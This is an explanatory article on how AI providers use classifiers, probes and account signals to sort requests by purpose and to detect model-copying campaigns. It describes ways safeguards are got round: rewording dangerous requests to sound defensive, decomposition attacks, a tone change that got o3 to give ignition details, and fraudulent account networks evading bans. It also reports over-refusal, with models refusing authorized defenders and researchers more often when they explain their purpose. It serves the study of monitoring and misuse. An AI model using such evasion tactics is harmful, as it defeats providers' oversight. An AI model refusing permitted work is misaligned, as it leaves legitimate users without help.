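# Classifying requests by purpose to decide who gets which AI model, and at what price

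## What it means to sort requests by purpose

Companies that offer large language models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, run classifiers on the requests they receive. A classifier is a program, often a smaller language model, that assigns a request, a conversation or an account to a category. The company uses the category to decide whether to answer in full, refuse, answer with a weaker model or require identification, and sometimes how much to charge. In 2026, these classifiers mainly cover cybersecurity, biology, copying models and building new ones. In each of these areas, the category serves as a purpose label, a stand-in for what the customer is trying to do.

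Sorting requests by purpose is difficult because people with different purposes can type the same words. Suppose the maker of a widely used web server announces a flaw in it, and someone asks how an attacker would exploit the flaw. A system administrator might ask to learn whether her employer's machines are at risk and how fast she has to patch them. A student might need the answer for a course. A criminal might ask because many owners have not patched yet. The same answer would serve all three. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) has an even plainer example, "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone repairing the code or someone looking for a way in.

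### Topic, intent and identity

The topic of the request is the exploitation of software. The intent is what the sender plans to do with the answer. The identity is who the sender is, including their profession and the permissions that go with it. Knowing one of these is not enough to infer the others, because a security professional can turn to crime and an anonymous teenager can have a good reason to ask.

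Topic is the easiest thing to identify from a request's text, but even that takes some work. For *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 1.7 million real chatbot prompts for questions about digital security and privacy. Two security researchers labelled a first sample of 1,325 prompts by hand and agreed on 83% of them before discussion. The team then built a classifier that combines the votes of three language models. On a test set, it found 86% of the security prompts, and 98% of the prompts it picked out were about security.

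Intent was harder to determine. One user cast the model as a security consultant and asked for the top 100 JavaScript exploits for the Chrome browser, "so we can review and fix them". Another wanted to make a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, "for educational purposes". Kim and colleagues discuss both among the harmful requests because an attacker could use the output, but that reason concerns the output rather than the user's intent. Security teams do review exploits, and nothing in the first prompt shows whether this user belonged to one.

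The fact that decides whether a request is legitimate often lies outside the conversation. Anthropic, describing the cybersecurity classifiers of its model Claude Fable 5, notes that professionals hired to test companies' defences develop exploits and break into systems as part of their daily work. The legitimate case differs from the harmful one in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Authorization is an agreement between the tester and the owner of the machines, so a classifier has at best indirect evidence of it.

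### The evidence a provider can use

The words of the request are the easiest evidence to collect and the easiest to change. The rest of the conversation and any files the user uploads add context. A reply that looks innocent on its own may mean something else when read with the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes replacing a classifier that looked only at the prompt with one that also follows the model's answer as it appears and judges the two together.

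Longer conversations can reveal intent gradually. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) describe a test conversation in which an AI agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and mails out the stolen data at message 68. They also test decomposition attacks, in which the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. A classifier that handles every message separately is unlikely to detect these attacks.

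A provider can also use its own model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model produces while processing text. A simple statistical formula called a probe can estimate from them whether an exchange concerns something dangerous. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe needs almost no extra computation, and providers use it as a first screen. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes a probe that screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. The probe's result and the output of a separate language model then together determine whether to block the exchange. Roughly, the first stage sorts by topic and the second is meant to sort by harm. Google's version, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), uses two cut-off scores and sends the cases between them to a model that needs more computation. Cunningham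 and colleagues found that probes pick up signals that an external classifier misses. But if the administrator and the criminal have word-for-word identical conversations, the activations contain nothing that could distinguish them.

To judge a request's purpose, a provider needs evidence from outside the request, such as the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a user can combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful whole. The model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, so two people may get different answers to the same request because of their past behaviour.

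Requests can also be sorted by the purpose the user states, but this is weak evidence because anyone can claim a harmless purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) mentions sophisticated actors who make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. OpenAI's help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises users whose answer did not appear to try again with a focus on a defensive outcome. It adds that new wording does not change whether a request is allowed. But a dishonest user can follow the same advice, so the classifier has to handle dangerous requests reworded to sound defensive.

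Verified identity is harder to fake than a stated purpose, but it is still only evidence of intent. OpenAI gives security professionals it has vetted fewer classifier-based refusals on work such as analysing malicious software. The GPT-6 Astra system card lists stolen accounts and use beyond the approved scope among the risks that remain with trusted users.

### What can follow from a label

The mildest consequence of flagging a request is a delay while a further check runs, after which the answer may still arrive. The system can also refuse the request or, less severely, use a fallback, in which a less capable model answers, as happens with Claude Fable 5. The effect of a flag can depend on how the customer connects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Claude Fable 5, reports that Anthropic's own apps switched to the weaker model automatically, while the programming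 interface refused the request unless the customer had set up a fallback.

Other consequences last beyond the request. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 into risk levels. An organization whose requests repeatedly reach the high levels gets an error and a warning email. If those requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organization loses access to the model. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI can temporarily suspend a single end user if the business tags each user with an identifier. Without those identifiers, the whole organization may temporarily lose access, so a label, correct or not, can cut off people who didn't send the suspicious request.

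A provider can also ask for proof of identity before it continues, or let the label affect the price. Anthropic already charges for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears but not for others, depending on which classifier flagged the request. In principle, a label could also lower the price, for instance through a research discount.

### How often a flag is wrong

Most classifiers produce a score, and the provider picks a threshold, the score at which the classifier flags the request. Two kinds of error follow. A false positive is a request that the classifier flags although it does not belong to the category, and a false negative is one that belongs there and slips through. Four quantities describe how common these are:

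- The false positive rate is the share of requests outside the category that the classifier flags.
- Recall is the share of requests inside the category that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged requests that do belong to the category.
- The base rate is the share of all requests that belong to the category.

Whether a block counts as an error depends on whether requests are classified by topic or by intent. In its post on biology, Anthropic counts a false positive when a classifier fires on content outside the scope it set, and that scope includes research with both beneficial and harmful uses. If the classifier blocks a vaccine researcher's request that falls within the scope, that counts as a correct detection, though it would be an error if judged by her intent. A classifier can therefore have a low false positive rate for a topic and still refuse a great many people who meant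 no harm.

Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. The classifier flags 99 of the 100 harmful requests and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged requests are harmful, so precision is about 1%. Nearly everyone the provider stops is innocent, even though the classifier is right about 99% of the requests in each group.

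The general formula, which *PhreshPhish* (2025) applies to detectors of fraudulent websites, is:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

A classifier's precision depends on the base rate, but its recall and false positive rate do not, as long as the kinds of requests within each group stay the same. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful instead of 100, the same classifier's precision would rise to 50%.

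*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the false positive rate is the limiting factor for a system that detects break-ins. The same is true in the example, where raising recall from 99% to 100% adds one harmful request to the 99 already caught and leaves precision at about 1%. For even half of the flags to be correct, the provider would have to cut the false positive rate to about one in 10,000.

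Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is general.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: flag only on strong evidence | 80% | 0.05% | 20 | about 500 | about 14% |
| As in the example | 99% | 1% | 1 | 9,999 | about 1% |
| Loose: flag on slight evidence | 100% | 5% | 0 | 49,995 | about 0.2% |

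The loose setting may be deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much harm a missed request would do, as well as on precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) likewise argues that the acceptable precision for defences against AI-assisted fraud depends on the burden of stepping in and the harm that doing so prevents. Since nobody knows base rates exactly, the paper also recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of them.

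Published test results rarely look as bad as the 1% above, partly because test sets contain far more misuse than real traffic. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge this about their own benchmark. They report recall with the false positive rate held below 10%, which is a sensible way to compare detectors, but a rate of 10% would flag almost 100,000 harmless requests in the example.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that gave a random attack a higher score than a random non-attack 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of them, the detector produced about 12 false alerts for every true one. Its precision, the share of alerts that were real attacks, was 11.7% when the other 98% of cases were all ordinary and harmless, and 3.9% when they were all hard to tell from attacks. If the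 same holds for cybersecurity requests, a classifier will do worst among security professionals, whose ordinary work looks most like an attack.

### Requests, sessions and users

Providers publish error figures in different units. Anthropic said at the launch of Claude Fable 5 that its safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system, which guards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, flagged 0.05% of production traffic. The first number looks a hundred times worse, yet the unit alone could produce such a gap. If each request has a 0.05% chance of a flag and a session contains 100 requests, about 4.9% of sessions will contain at least one. Someone who has 20 such sessions has a 63% chance of meeting a flag at some point. (The two systems also cover different subjects, so the figures would not be comparable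 even in the same unit. And both count all flags, right or wrong, so neither is a false positive rate.)

The calculation assumes that flags fall at random, but they probably cluster. A novelist may never see one, while a person who tests networks for a living sees them every day. An average per request hides this, and even a figure per user does not show how often the affected users are stopped.

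Clustering also weakens an otherwise good remedy, waiting for repeated signals before acting against a user. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses such waiting policies for computer networks, where so few users are hackers that a single alarm is weak evidence. Suppose the million requests in the example came from a million users, each of whom then sends a second request of the same kind. If the classifier's errors were independent, 98 harmful users and about 100 harmless ones would get two flags, and precision would rise from 1% to about 50%. But the network tester gets the second flag for the same reason as the first, so waiting protects her much less.

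The consequences of an error change again when the label brings a benefit. Someone who is wrongly refused loses an answer, usually notices, and may be able to appeal. Someone who wrongly receives a discount loses nothing and has no reason to report it, so the provider will find the mistake only by checking. The provider loses money on these mistakes, but it can cap the loss. A harmful request that gets through may injure people who have no dealings with the provider, whereas a researcher who is missed by a discount classifier still gets her answer at full price. More customers also have a reason to deceive a discount classifier, since every paying customer would gain by appearing to qualify, while few have any reason to disguise themselves from a classifier that looks for criminals.

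## Experiments on reading intent from the words of a request

To find out whether a model responds to a user's intent or only to the topic, an experimenter has to change only the intent behind a task. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 115 tasks. Each task appears as a benign request, a malicious request and a dual-use request that could serve either purpose. Four more prompts per task reword the dual-use request without changing its meaning, for a total of 805 prompts. The tasks cover seven kinds of harm, such as fraud and the use of dangerous substances, and six kinds of help, such as explaining, planning and troubleshooting.

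GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each one expressed the right intent. Twenty models then answered them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded every answer for harm and helpfulness. Uppaal and colleagues report the average share of answers that were safe, and also on how many tasks a model was safe with all three intents. The two figures can differ widely, since a model that handles every benign and malicious request safely but fails on every dual-use one gives safe answers 67% of the time but is never safe with all three intents on the same task. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar averages, but GPT-5.4 was safe with all three intents more often.

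The most worrying result came from the reworded dual-use prompts. Averaged over the models, all five wordings got a safe answer for 53% of requests and an unsafe one for 21%. For the remaining 25%, the answers were mixed, although the five wordings meant the same thing. Some of this variation may be chance, because most of the models ran at default settings, which can produce different answers to the same prompt. But if wording has even half the effect these results suggest, an honest user's result depends partly on wording she didn't think about, and a dishonest user can try several versions.

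Uppaal and colleagues also looked at why models failed. They took the dual-use prompts that each model had answered unsafely, showed them to the model again without its answers, and asked whether each prompt should get a full answer, a limited one or a refusal. Some models mostly chose the full answer, so they had missed the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, even though it had given unsafe detail the first time. A model can apparently judge a request well and still answer it badly, which is one argument for having a separate classifier judge requests.

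The automatic grader was least accurate on dual-use answers, the most important category. On a sample that people also rated, it scored the harm of these answers 0.71 points lower than people did, on a scale from 0 to 3, so the true share of unsafe answers may be higher. The prompts are also artificial and aren't part of a longer conversation. In the malicious prompts, the intent is clear from the text, but a real criminal could leave it out, which would make the request a dual-use one.

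### Naming the intent before judging

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) tested whether a classifier makes fewer mistakes if it first writes down what the user wants. To find prompts whose wording misleads, they trained three small classifiers on part of WildGuardMix, an existing collection of labelled safety prompts, and ran them on the rest. They kept the prompts to which the classifiers together gave a 35% to 65% probability of harm. Six students then described the aim behind each prompt in one sentence and rated its harm on a four-point scale. This produced 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts, since some prompts went to more than one student.

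In the simplest comparison, Ferrao and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to output only "safe" or "harmful" and another to write the intent before the label. They measured both by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. On two sets of prompts from other sources, the first copy scored 0.668 and the second scored 0.750. A copy without this training that reasoned step by step before giving a label scored 0.687, so extra reasoning alone does not explain the gain.

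The best classifier came from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training makes the high-reward ones more likely. One version was rewarded only for the correct label. The other also had to describe the intent in a way that another model judged to match the student's description. Both versions wrote out an intent, so comparing them shows how much an accurate description helps. Rewarding the description as well raised average F1 across five public test sets from 0.818 to 0.836. GPT-5.4 scored 0.815 without special training, and the best existing safety classifier scored 0.809.

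That gain is modest and uneven. F1 rose on three of the test sets and fell on the other two, from 0.833 to 0.808 in the worse case. Another method trained the model to prefer the student's description to a wrong one, but its results depended a good deal on chance. The selected run scored 0.812, while ten runs averaged 0.795, barely above the 0.792 the model scored before this step.

In several cases, the simpler classifier correctly described a harmless aim but still called the prompt harmful, apparently because of an alarming word. Rewarding accurate descriptions of intent corrected some of these errors. But about 30% of the simpler classifier's errors remained under every improved method Ferrao and colleagues examined, and dual-use requests were prominent among them.

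The classifier here learns a reader's impression of intent. The students had instructions to work from the prompt alone and not to assume any motive that the text did not support. This rule was sensible, since they could not ask the people who wrote the prompts, but it means that even a classifier with a perfect score would be only as good as a careful reader.

### Judging the answer instead of the intent

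If intent is this hard to read, a provider might do better to work on how the model answers. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how this would affect users in *Let Them Down Easy!*. They gave 480 people in the United States neutral-looking questions and a motive to imagine having for each. For example, a participant might ask for well-known jokes either to fill a humorous gift book or to use them against some group. Each question got either a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal: a flat no, a no with reasons, an offer of related material, or "partial compliance", which gives general information without usable detail.

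The motive hardly affected the 3,840 ratings. They depended most on whether the answer matched the participant's expectations, and the style of refusal also made a large difference. Partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Full answers got the highest ratings even when the motive was malicious, but these ratings measure satisfaction, not safety.

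Zheng and colleagues conclude that designers should work on improving refusals before improving detection of intent, though they add that accurate detection still helps direct refusals at the right people. The role-play limits the evidence for putting refusals first, because someone who only imagines needing an answer loses nothing when it doesn't come, unlike a real administrator with a compromised server. Partial compliance also has a drawback that such ratings would miss. The answer is vague by design and contains no open refusal, so the administrator may think it is everything the model knows. After an open refusal, she would at least know to look elsewhere or appeal.

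*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates one reason OpenAI moved away from judging requests by intent. It describes two requests to OpenAI's model o3 for the same technical details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that asked bluntly how to light the charge. OpenAI had trained o3 to comply or refuse according to the intent implied by the prompt, so a change of tone was enough to get the information.

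Their alternative, safe completion, trains the model on the safety of what it writes. During reinforcement learning, each answer to a safety-related prompt gets two scores between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

To use invented numbers, a complete set of dangerous instructions might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward would be 0. A curt refusal is safe but barely helps the user, so its reward might be 0.1. An answer that withholds the dangerous figures, explains why and points to the relevant safety standards might get 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the rules allow. OpenAI also changed the rules. Those on wrongdoing used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice on it, and now depend on whether the answer would make the harmful act materially easier.

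Yuan and colleagues still needed intent to report their results, and they used a three-level scale:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Benign | The request is clearly not harmful |
| Dual-use | The intent is unclear; the request may look harmless but has harmful uses |
| Malicious | The user states or strongly implies a harmful intent |

A model assigned the level from the prompt alone. Yuan and colleagues concede that such labels are "relatively subjective", giving "exploit this buffer overflow" as an example, and that their classifier tended to label arguably dual-use prompts malicious. The person behind a dual-use request has an intent, but the text doesn't reveal it, so the middle level describes only the available evidence.

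Safe-completion training was tested on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5, which was trained this way, gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Its answers were also more helpful at every level of intent, and its unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. On a separate set of biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

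GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides safety training, so a controlled experiment is better evidence. OpenAI ran one with two otherwise matching models, one trained to refuse and the other to complete safely. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's rules, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The method's main benefit therefore seems to be more help for users at about the same level of safety.

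OpenSafeIntent casts some doubt on one part of the recipe, the idea that a general answer is a safe one. Uppaal and colleagues sorted the answers to dual-use prompts by style. Their grader judged 58% of the high-level answers unsafe, slightly more than the 52% for answers that simply did what the user asked. An overview without instructions can still reveal where a system is weak. Answers that first turned the request into a safer task, and then gave concrete help with that, were unsafe in only 19% of cases. (The grader did not apply OpenAI's rules, which permit some general information about wrongdoing, so the 58% isn't a measure of how often OpenAI's method fails by its own standard.)

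Intent still matters under safe completion. If a user says he wants to blow up a building, OpenAI's policy requires the model to refuse even general information that it would give to others. But the method has an advantage in the large middle group, because the provider no longer has to decide whether the administrator or the criminal is asking. It can give both an answer that helps the administrator somewhat and hopefully helps the criminal very little.

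A research discount that depends on the user's purpose requires evidence of that purpose, which safe completion was designed to do without. Suppose a user asks for a program that measures how often a chatbot flatters people. An academic could use it to study the problem, and a company could use it to improve a product before launch. The code is the same and harmless in both cases, so the provider can't tell by inspecting it which of them should pay less. The provider could give a smaller discount in doubtful cases, but then both would receive it. It could also subsidise this type of program for everyone, but that would be a discount by topic.

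### When users state their purpose

The user is the obvious source of evidence about a request's purpose, but in one small experiment, stating a research purpose made models refuse more often. A 2025 forum post, *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, reports the experiment. The author was building a set of harmless prompts to accompany HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful ones, and asked models to rewrite harmful requests, given with their context, as safe ones of the same length and technical level. The author ran 100 items three times on four models, with and without the phrase "for AI safety research".

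With the phrase, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave partial or poorer results instead of refusing, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, completed the task. The author suspects that the public versions of well-aligned models are less useful for safety research, and that this puts researchers outside the large companies at a disadvantage.

The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. Running the same 100 items three times shows how much the answers vary between runs, but it doesn't add new kinds of request. The author tried one phrase and describes no comparison with another, such as "for a magazine article", so the effect may not be specific to safety research. The task had a harmless aim, but each prompt contained a harmful request, and the phrase may have drawn attention to it. Two of the four models refused more, and providers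 have since replaced all four.

A larger study, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), found a similar effect in cybersecurity. It used 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Unlike the other experiments, it had independent knowledge of the users' purpose. They were all defending systems with permission, so every refusal was a mistake if judged by intent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B together refused 12.2% of the prompts. They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the competition, the defending team or some other sign of authorization, and 11.6% of those that did not.

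Students may have mentioned their authorization mainly when a request sounded bad. To test this, Campbell and colleagues had a model remove the mention from refused prompts without changing the technical content. The refusal rate for these tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence, but they don't describe resending the refused prompts unchanged as a control. Some would probably have succeeded on a second try, and because the rewritten prompts had all been refused, the rate could hardly have risen.

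There are other reasons for caution. Campbell and colleagues identified refusals by searching the answers for set phrases, including warnings that something "could be used for" harm, so an answer that helped but added a warning could count as a refusal. In a sample of 200 answers, this method counted 50% as refusals, while human readers counted 35%. Their most striking figure is a 50% refusal rate for prompts that mentioned authorization and also contained a word such as "exploit" or "payload", but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such prompts.

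Still, any rise in refusals when honest people explain themselves is a bad sign for sorting requests by stated purpose. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate such statements with attackers, who often make them falsely. If the second explanation is right, the association is reasonable on average but wrong for every student in the competition. If saying "for AI safety research" earned a discount, more people would soon say it falsely, and the phrase would become an even less reliable sign of who was using it.

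### How far people agree about a label

All of these experiments need a correct answer to compare the classifier with, and apart from the competition, that answer comes from human readers or from models that stand in for them. How well readers agree with one another therefore limits how well anyone can check a classifier. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, written κ, which discounts the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

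κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If two raters each call half of the prompts harmful, they would agree on 50% by chance, so a κ of 0.55 means they agree on 77.5%.

That is the κ Ferrao and colleagues found for their students' judgements of safe and harmful. They had deliberately picked difficult prompts, so disagreement on more than one in five is less poor a result than it sounds. The students also agreed only moderately with the prompts' earlier labels, reversing 27.5% of them. Slightly more prompts moved from safe to harmful than the other way.

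Ordinary conversations should be easier to classify, because the users had no discount to gain and mostly no refusal to avoid. The largest study of these is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, which classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic and by whether they concerned work. GPT-5 labeled each message with the ten preceding messages as context, but was given no information about the user's job or education. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the researchers did not read the messages, in order to protect privacy. They compared the classifier with human raters on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

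According to Thoughtful Technologist's commentary, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, this check covered 149 conversations, and the human raters often disagreed with one another. Their agreement (κ) was 0.46 on the topic of the conversation and 0.13, hardly better than chance, on the quality of the interaction, which a reader has to infer from how the user reacts.

| What people judged | Material | Agreement beyond chance |
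|---|---|---|
| Whether a prompt has both good and harmful uses (Uppaal and colleagues) | Prompts written to have both | 0.95 |
| Whether an answer is a refusal (Campbell and colleagues) | 200 answers to competition prompts | 0.80 |
| Whether a prompt is safe or harmful (Ferrao and colleagues) | 225 prompts chosen for difficulty | 0.55 |
| What a conversation is about (Chatterji and colleagues) | 149 public conversations | 0.46 |
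| How well the interaction went (Chatterji and colleagues) | The same conversations | 0.13 |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Uppaal and colleagues asked their raters to confirm a label instead of choosing one, and measured agreement with a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, which suits questions to which nearly every answer is yes. The ChatGPT study used 24 topics, which leave more room for disagreement than a choice between safe and harmful. Still, the near-perfect agreement at the top of the table was on prompts that a model wrote to fit a definition, and agreement was much lower when people had to interpret requests that nobody had written to fit the labels.

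None of these figures measures agreement about the purpose of an ordinary conversation. Raters would probably agree less about purpose than about topic. Thoughtful Technologist gives the example of someone learning to program in Python, who may be preparing for a new career or doing it for fun. Every message could be the same in both cases, which would leave a rater no basis for choosing between work and leisure.

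Labels can be useful even when the people assigning them often disagree, because individual mistakes partly cancel out over many examples. Ferrao and colleagues got a better classifier when they replaced the original labels with their students' imperfect ones (F1 rose from 0.800 to 0.811, and to 0.822 when they added the descriptions of intent). Imperfect labels may also be good enough for statistics like the share of work-related messages. But if a customer disputes the label on her conversation, and two careful readers would often disagree about it, the provider can't settle the dispute by having a person read it again.

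## Detecting attempts to copy a model through its answers

Reading a single conversation more carefully helps even less in detecting someone who wants to copy a model, because every request the copier sends may be ordinary. The copier uses distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. They send the stronger model many prompts, collect the answers and train a weaker model to imitate them. They can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker one's attempts or write practice tasks for it.

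AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions for customers. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, because a competitor could otherwise quickly and cheaply copy capabilities that were expensive to develop. The procedure is the same in both cases, so whether it is legitimate depends on who does it and with whose permission, just as security professionals may break into computer systems when they are under contract to do so.

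### The campaigns against Claude

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
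|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers against a rubric, censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions | Synchronized traffic, shared payment methods, request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision, later Claude's reasoning | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
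| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

Most of the evidence pointing to a particular company came from outside the prompts. The prompts helped show that the activity was unusual. DeepSeek's prompts, for instance, asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces training material for a reasoning model. Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions and that other companies confirmed some of them. But it hasn't published the underlying records, and its post includes no reply from the three companies.

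The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could also reach. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services that resell it. These services spread their traffic over many accounts and several cloud platforms, so banning one account achieves little. New accounts replaced banned ones within hours, according to Just Security, a site on law and security policy. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. A ban can thus cut off someone who bought access from a reseller and knows nothing about distillation, though that person may be breaking the rules on regional access.

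Anthropic says that people most often set up fraudulent accounts through educational accounts, security research programmes and startup organizations. It has tightened verification for all of them, so genuine students and researchers now have to prove more about themselves. It does not say what the new checks consist of or how many genuine applicants fail them.

### Legitimate users who look like copiers

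Anthropic gives an example prompt, similar to those it saw, that casts Claude as an expert data analyst and asks for insights supported by "complete and transparent reasoning". Any marketing department might send the same prompt for ordinary work. It became suspicious only because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

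The signs of copying are volume, repetition, narrow focus and coordination, but plenty of honest work has them too. An academic building a dataset may send one template 50,000 times with a few words changed. Researchers often have a model grade answers against a rubric, as DeepSeek did. During its campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release, but an organization that compares models professionally would also switch on the first day. A firm with a large batch of documents to process may spread the job over several accounts to finish sooner.

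Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, measured how well a provider can tell a copier's accounts from ordinary users' accounts by their requests alone. Khilar took about a million real messages from WildChat, treated each IP address as an account, and added 50 simulated accounts working for a copier. Together, the simulated accounts sent about 1,640 requests a week, but each sent only as many as a typical user, so none stood out by volume.

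The detector makes a numerical profile of the topics each account asks about and compares it with traffic from the previous four weeks. It then looks for a group of accounts whose topics deviate in the same direction, and raises an alarm if this group is more unusual than the groups found in earlier weeks without copying. On 17 weeks of data not used to design it, the method caught simple copying campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. In earlier tests, detectors that examine one account at a time caught almost none. When the copier mixed ordinary requests into every account's traffic, the best version of the method still caught 50% to 96%.

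These are good results, but the 2% figure doesn't show how the detector treats the users who matter most here. Khilar also simulated a harmless group that ran a standard set of maths problems through the model from three or ten accounts. The detector flagged this group in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as it flagged copying, because it responds to any coordinated change of topic, whatever the reason.

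A cleverer detector would not get around this, as Khilar shows with a short proof. Suppose a harmless group appears in a share π of weeks and its requests follow exactly the same statistical pattern as a copier's. The detector must then respond to the harmless group as often as to the copier, and each of those responses is a false alarm. If the provider tolerates false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, it follows that:

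highest possible detection rate = α / π

If α is 1% and such a group appears in 20% of weeks, no detector that relies only on the requests can catch the copier more than 5% of the time. To do better, the provider needs other evidence that distinguishes evaluators from copiers, most obviously their identities.

Khilar's simulation also made detection easier by giving the copier 14% to 50% of the accounts. At shares of 2.5% or less, no method combined an acceptable false alarm rate with a useful detection rate, and a real provider would probably face a much smaller share than that. But evading detection made copying less effective. When Khilar trained a small model on the answers from each type of campaign, the campaigns that escaped every detector produced at most 42% of the improvement in maths that the most effective campaign did.

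### Timing and other signals

Accounts can also give themselves away by when they are busy. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, looks only at the time each request arrives and the time its answer ends. Suppose eight programs share 40 accounts, and each program waits for an answer before sending its next request. At most eight requests are then in progress at any moment. Whenever one account falls idle, another soon takes over, so the total hardly changes. Khilar measures this with a ratio:

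R = variance of the total number of requests in progress / sum of the variances of the individual accounts

R is about 1 for unrelated accounts and lower for accounts that take turns. In one test, R was 0.096 for a simulated campaign that picked its accounts at random and 0.097 for a legitimate company that spread its work over ten accounts in the same way. Timing can therefore reveal that accounts share software, but not what the software is for.

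On three hours of real logs from Chutes, a public platform that runs AI models, the method flagged at most 4% of randomly chosen groups of accounts. It also found 46 accounts that each completed 183 to 191 requests in an hour, almost certainly because one program was distributing requests among them in turn. Nobody can tell from the logs whether that program was copying a model.

Khilar recommends using timing mainly to find the rest of a campaign once other evidence has exposed part of it. Given a fifth of the accounts in a simulated group, timing ranked the remaining ones above unrelated accounts 94% to 100% of the time for several types of group, including the legitimate company. If a provider wrongly flags one of a firm's accounts, the same technique could lead it to all the others.

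Published false positive rates for other detectors vary widely. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares seven methods, whose rates on one test ranged from 0.7% to 11.3%. The best method measures how far the current mix of requests has moved from normal traffic. It detected 65% of attacks when copying made up 5% of the traffic, and all of them at 10% or more. But when Khilar tested a detector based on the same measure on real chat messages, the false positive rate was 11.6%, although the threshold was set for 1%. Ordinary traffic changes from week to week, so a detector tuned on earlier traffic may misclassify later requests.

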